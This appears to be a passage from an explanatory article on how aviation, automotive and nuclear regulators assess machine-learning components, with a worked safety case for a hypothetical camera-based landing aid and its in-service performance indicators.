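The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most detailed requirements for the learned part itself. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a 2025 comparison by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies, describes EASA's approach as "learning assurance". Developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process by documenting how they collected and labelled the data, testing on independent data, and giving a numerical bound on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs. They also have to show that the network still performs as trained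 once it runs on the aircraft's computer.

Safety cases for neural networks need new kinds of evidence partly because test coverage is no longer meaningful. Engineers normally check that their tests have exercised every part of the code. In a neural network, a single input exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

Even with this evidence, EASA initially excludes learned components that contain level A or B items, and accepts only those trained on labelled examples before use. It also does not allow a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system. At a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) stressed that the effort should match both the safety risk and the reliance placed on the AI. For example, a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

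Much of the European framework is still in draft. EASA proposed specifications in November 2025. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply them to each branch of aviation, but EASA's September list of recent work did not include one. In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on operations with no person present, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

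The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products. Its first notable case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial at level D, since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company submitted the network's design, operating domain, training data, training process and test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could satisfy existing rules. The FAA did not relax its usual requirements for the network.

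The FAA focuses more on the finished network than on the process that produced it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects applicants to set requirements for six properties, including the expected error, the sensitivity to small input changes and a statistical level of confidence in the output. Designers can therefore account for uncertainty in the safety case, but they still have to show that the deployed system meets the requirements.

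The two regulators had hoped to converge on a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, but its developers, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were still consulting on a seventh draft in August 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first issue in mid-2026, limited to levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. Learned components therefore still cannot be approved for the most critical aviation functions, at least under either regulator's general guidance.

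Road vehicles have no such ceiling, although perception errors can be fatal in cars as well as aircraft. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but does not set an acceptable level of risk. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on the data, requirements and safety argument for AI in vehicles. The UN rules approved in June 2026 assess the whole automated driving system, including the manufacturer's safety management and in-service reports. The manufacturer therefore must decide how much credit to give the camera network and justify that figure. This flexibility makes driverless cars possible under these rules, but it also lets two manufacturers give similar networks very different credit.

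Adelard's advice for nuclear sites is much stricter. Adelard concludes that an AI component can't currently be as reliable as conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. A company can instead argue that the system tolerates the component's failures, that other parts prevent those failures from causing harm, or that the component removes more risk than it adds. For the last argument, the company must also show that it has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. The evidence should include relevant, trustworthy and sufficient data. If the company changes the training process, it will probably have to validate the network again from the start.

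Adelard divides AI systems into those that provide information, give advice, exercise limited control or act with full autonomy, and recommends developing assurance methods for the first three before attempting the fourth. It expects full autonomy to be acceptable only where safety isn't at stake or external constraints limit what the system can do, as with a robot in an enclosed space. The report is advice, and the regulator has not necessarily adopted it. It also isn't entirely independent support for Bloomfield and Rushby, because Bloomfield co-wrote Adelard's earlier 2021 report on the subject.

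Adelard also rejects stated uncertainty more firmly than the other documents do. It advises against treating a confidence value as a probability, using it in reliability calculations or relying on it in operation, because there is little evidence that such values match the actual chance of error. This objection, like the sceptic's, applies less to a bound calculated by counting errors in representative tests.

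ASTM F3269, written for unmanned aircraft and extended beyond them in a 2021 revision, describes how to keep an aircraft within safe limits when it contains functions too complex to verify. The safety case then depends mainly on the guard that enforces those limits. If the guard is a geofence, for example, the network that flies the aircraft may need little safety evidence of its own.

### A safety case for a landing aid

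A safety case that depends on an uncertainty threshold must specify which hazard the threshold reduces, why the uncertainty estimate is credible, how dangerous the fallback is, and how often the system will use it.

Take an imaginary landing aid for airliners. A camera network estimates the aircraft's position relative to the runway, together with a stated uncertainty, and the autopilot follows the estimate down to 200 feet. There, the pilots must see the runway and land by hand, or go around. A conventional monitor compares the camera's position with satellite navigation throughout. The aircraft also goes around if the stated uncertainty stays above the threshold for one second, or if the monitor finds a large disagreement. The main claim is that dangerously wrong guidance goes uncorrected on at most one approach in a million, without counting on the pilots to notice it. The supporting claims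 might be:

1. **Hazard:** the danger is a position that is wrong by more than 15 metres sideways while the stated uncertainty is below the threshold.
2. **Uncertainty figure:** this happens on at most one approach in 1,000.
3. **Monitor:** the monitor has at most a one in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that would make it miss such an error.
4. **Fallback:** the extra go-arounds add much less risk than the target allows.
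5. **Availability:** the aid breaks off at most one approach in 100.

For the second claim, engineers need about 3,000 approaches (not images) without such an error, drawn from the runways, weather and light in which the aid will operate. The aid uses the network's stated uncertainty only to decide which estimates to reject. The figure of one in 1,000 comes from counting approaches, so the safety case doesn't have to treat the stated uncertainty as a probability.

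An assessor who followed Adelard's advice strictly would give no credit for this sorting and count every wrong estimate, including those above the threshold. If the network is badly wrong on one approach in 100 without the threshold, the monitor's chance of a fault would have to fall to one in 10,000. Whether that is worth the extra work depends on how strongly the 3,000 approaches support the threshold.

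The third claim relies on satellite navigation because its errors have a different source from the camera's. A misaligned camera can shift the whole runway in the image without distorting its shape, but the resulting position will disagree with the satellite position. If jamming makes satellite navigation unavailable, the aid can no longer make this check and must stop guiding the aircraft, so the availability claim has to account for jamming.

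A safety case needs separate evidence for inputs unlike the training data. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, lists among its objectives that autonomous systems should tolerate such inputs. The neural network doesn't have to interpret them correctly. For the landing aid, engineers could stage approaches with unusual runway markings, smoke or a dirty lens and check that the aircraft goes around, even if the neural network still reports high confidence.

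The fallback also carries risk. Suppose a go-around has a one in a million chance of causing an accident that a normal landing would have avoided. Breaking off one approach in 100 adds a risk of one in 100 million per approach, which is small compared with the target. A stricter threshold that broke off one approach in five would add one in 5 million, a fifth of the target, so it would be worthwhile only if it prevented more harm than that.

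Go-arounds also tend to cluster, because a condition that caused the first rejection, such as low sun, may well cause a second. If 1% of first approaches were rejected and half of those flights were rejected again, one flight in 200 would have two rejections in a row, compared with one in 10,000 if rejections were independent. The safety case must show that these aircraft have enough fuel to reach an airport where they can land without the aid.

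The one-second delay protects availability. Suppose the aid checks ten images a second for 60 seconds, and each check has an independent one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. If a single alarm were enough to break off the approach, 45% of approaches would end in a go-around:

$$1 - 0.999^{600} \approx 0.45$$

Waiting for a full second of alarms removes nearly all of these, but an aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers 70 metres in that time. The case has to show that following bad guidance for that distance is harmless, even close to 200 feet.

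This argument might suit a landing aid for clear weather. In thick fog the pilots could not see the runway at 200 feet, so safety would depend far more on an aid used all the way to the ground. EASA would probably not accept a learned component in that role currently, because the consequences of an error would push it towards level A or B.

### Testing the assumptions in service

The 3,000 test approaches show how the aid performed before it entered service. To check whether the safety case's claims remain true in service, engineers can use safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits. If an indicator passes its limit, a claim is in doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should stay at least one metre from pedestrians. The car can come closer without hitting anyone, but if it does so too often, it isn't working as the safety case assumed. If only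 one car does this, its sensors may be dirty or faulty, whereas a pattern across the fleet points to a problem with the design or the safety case. UL 4600 has extensive requirements for such indicators.

Indicators can reveal a problem long before there are enough accidents to count. If 100 aircraft each make four landings a day with the aid, they complete a million approaches in just under seven years. An event that should occur on one approach in a million is therefore a poor guide to whether the aid is getting worse. Useful early indicators would include:

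- how often the camera's error exceeds the range it stated
- how often the monitor overrules the camera
- how many approaches end in a go-around, and how many of those are followed by another
- the mix of runways, weather and light

The last of these can reveal a problem even if the network hasn't changed. Suppose it makes a dangerous, confident error on 0.05% of approaches by day and 0.4% at night. If 10% of approaches are at night, the average is 0.085%, within the claimed 0.1%. If the airline moves to a schedule with 40% at night, the average rises to 0.19%. Adelard therefore advises defining the operating domain by how often different inputs occur, as well as by their limits.

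For the first indicator, engineers can reconstruct each aircraft's path after landing and compare it with the camera's estimates. If they check one estimate per approach, always at the same height, they can count how many errors fall outside the range that should contain 99% of them. They would expect 30 in 3,000 approaches, which the fleet completes in about eight days. An alarm set at 46 would go off by chance in about one such period in 250, but would detect a doubling of the rate of these errors about 97% of the time.

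If the count is instead 75, or 2.5% of approaches, the true rate could be about 3%, allowing for chance. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their spread would then be about 1.2 times the network's stated uncertainty. Until engineers find the cause, they should reduce by about a sixth the maximum stated uncertainty at which the aid may continue, and widen its margins to match.

The stricter threshold will cause more go-arounds. If their share rises from 1% to 3%, the availability claim fails and the risk from the fallback triples, so engineers have to recheck the whole argument, not just the claim that prompted the change. It may be better to stop using the aid in the conditions that produce the bad estimates. If they all come from one runway, the airline can remove that runway from the operating domain. If they all come from one aircraft, its camera needs checking. If large errors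 now occur with small stated uncertainties, lowering the threshold won't catch them, and the airline should withdraw the aid.

Some safety cases adjust their confidence automatically as indicators change. Tightening the threshold automatically is reasonable as long as the extra go-arounds stay within their limit. Loosening it should require a new review, because a run of good results among accepted estimates is weak evidence that the ones the aid rejected were right. The engineers would first have to check those rejected estimates against the reconstructed paths and show that enough of them were right.
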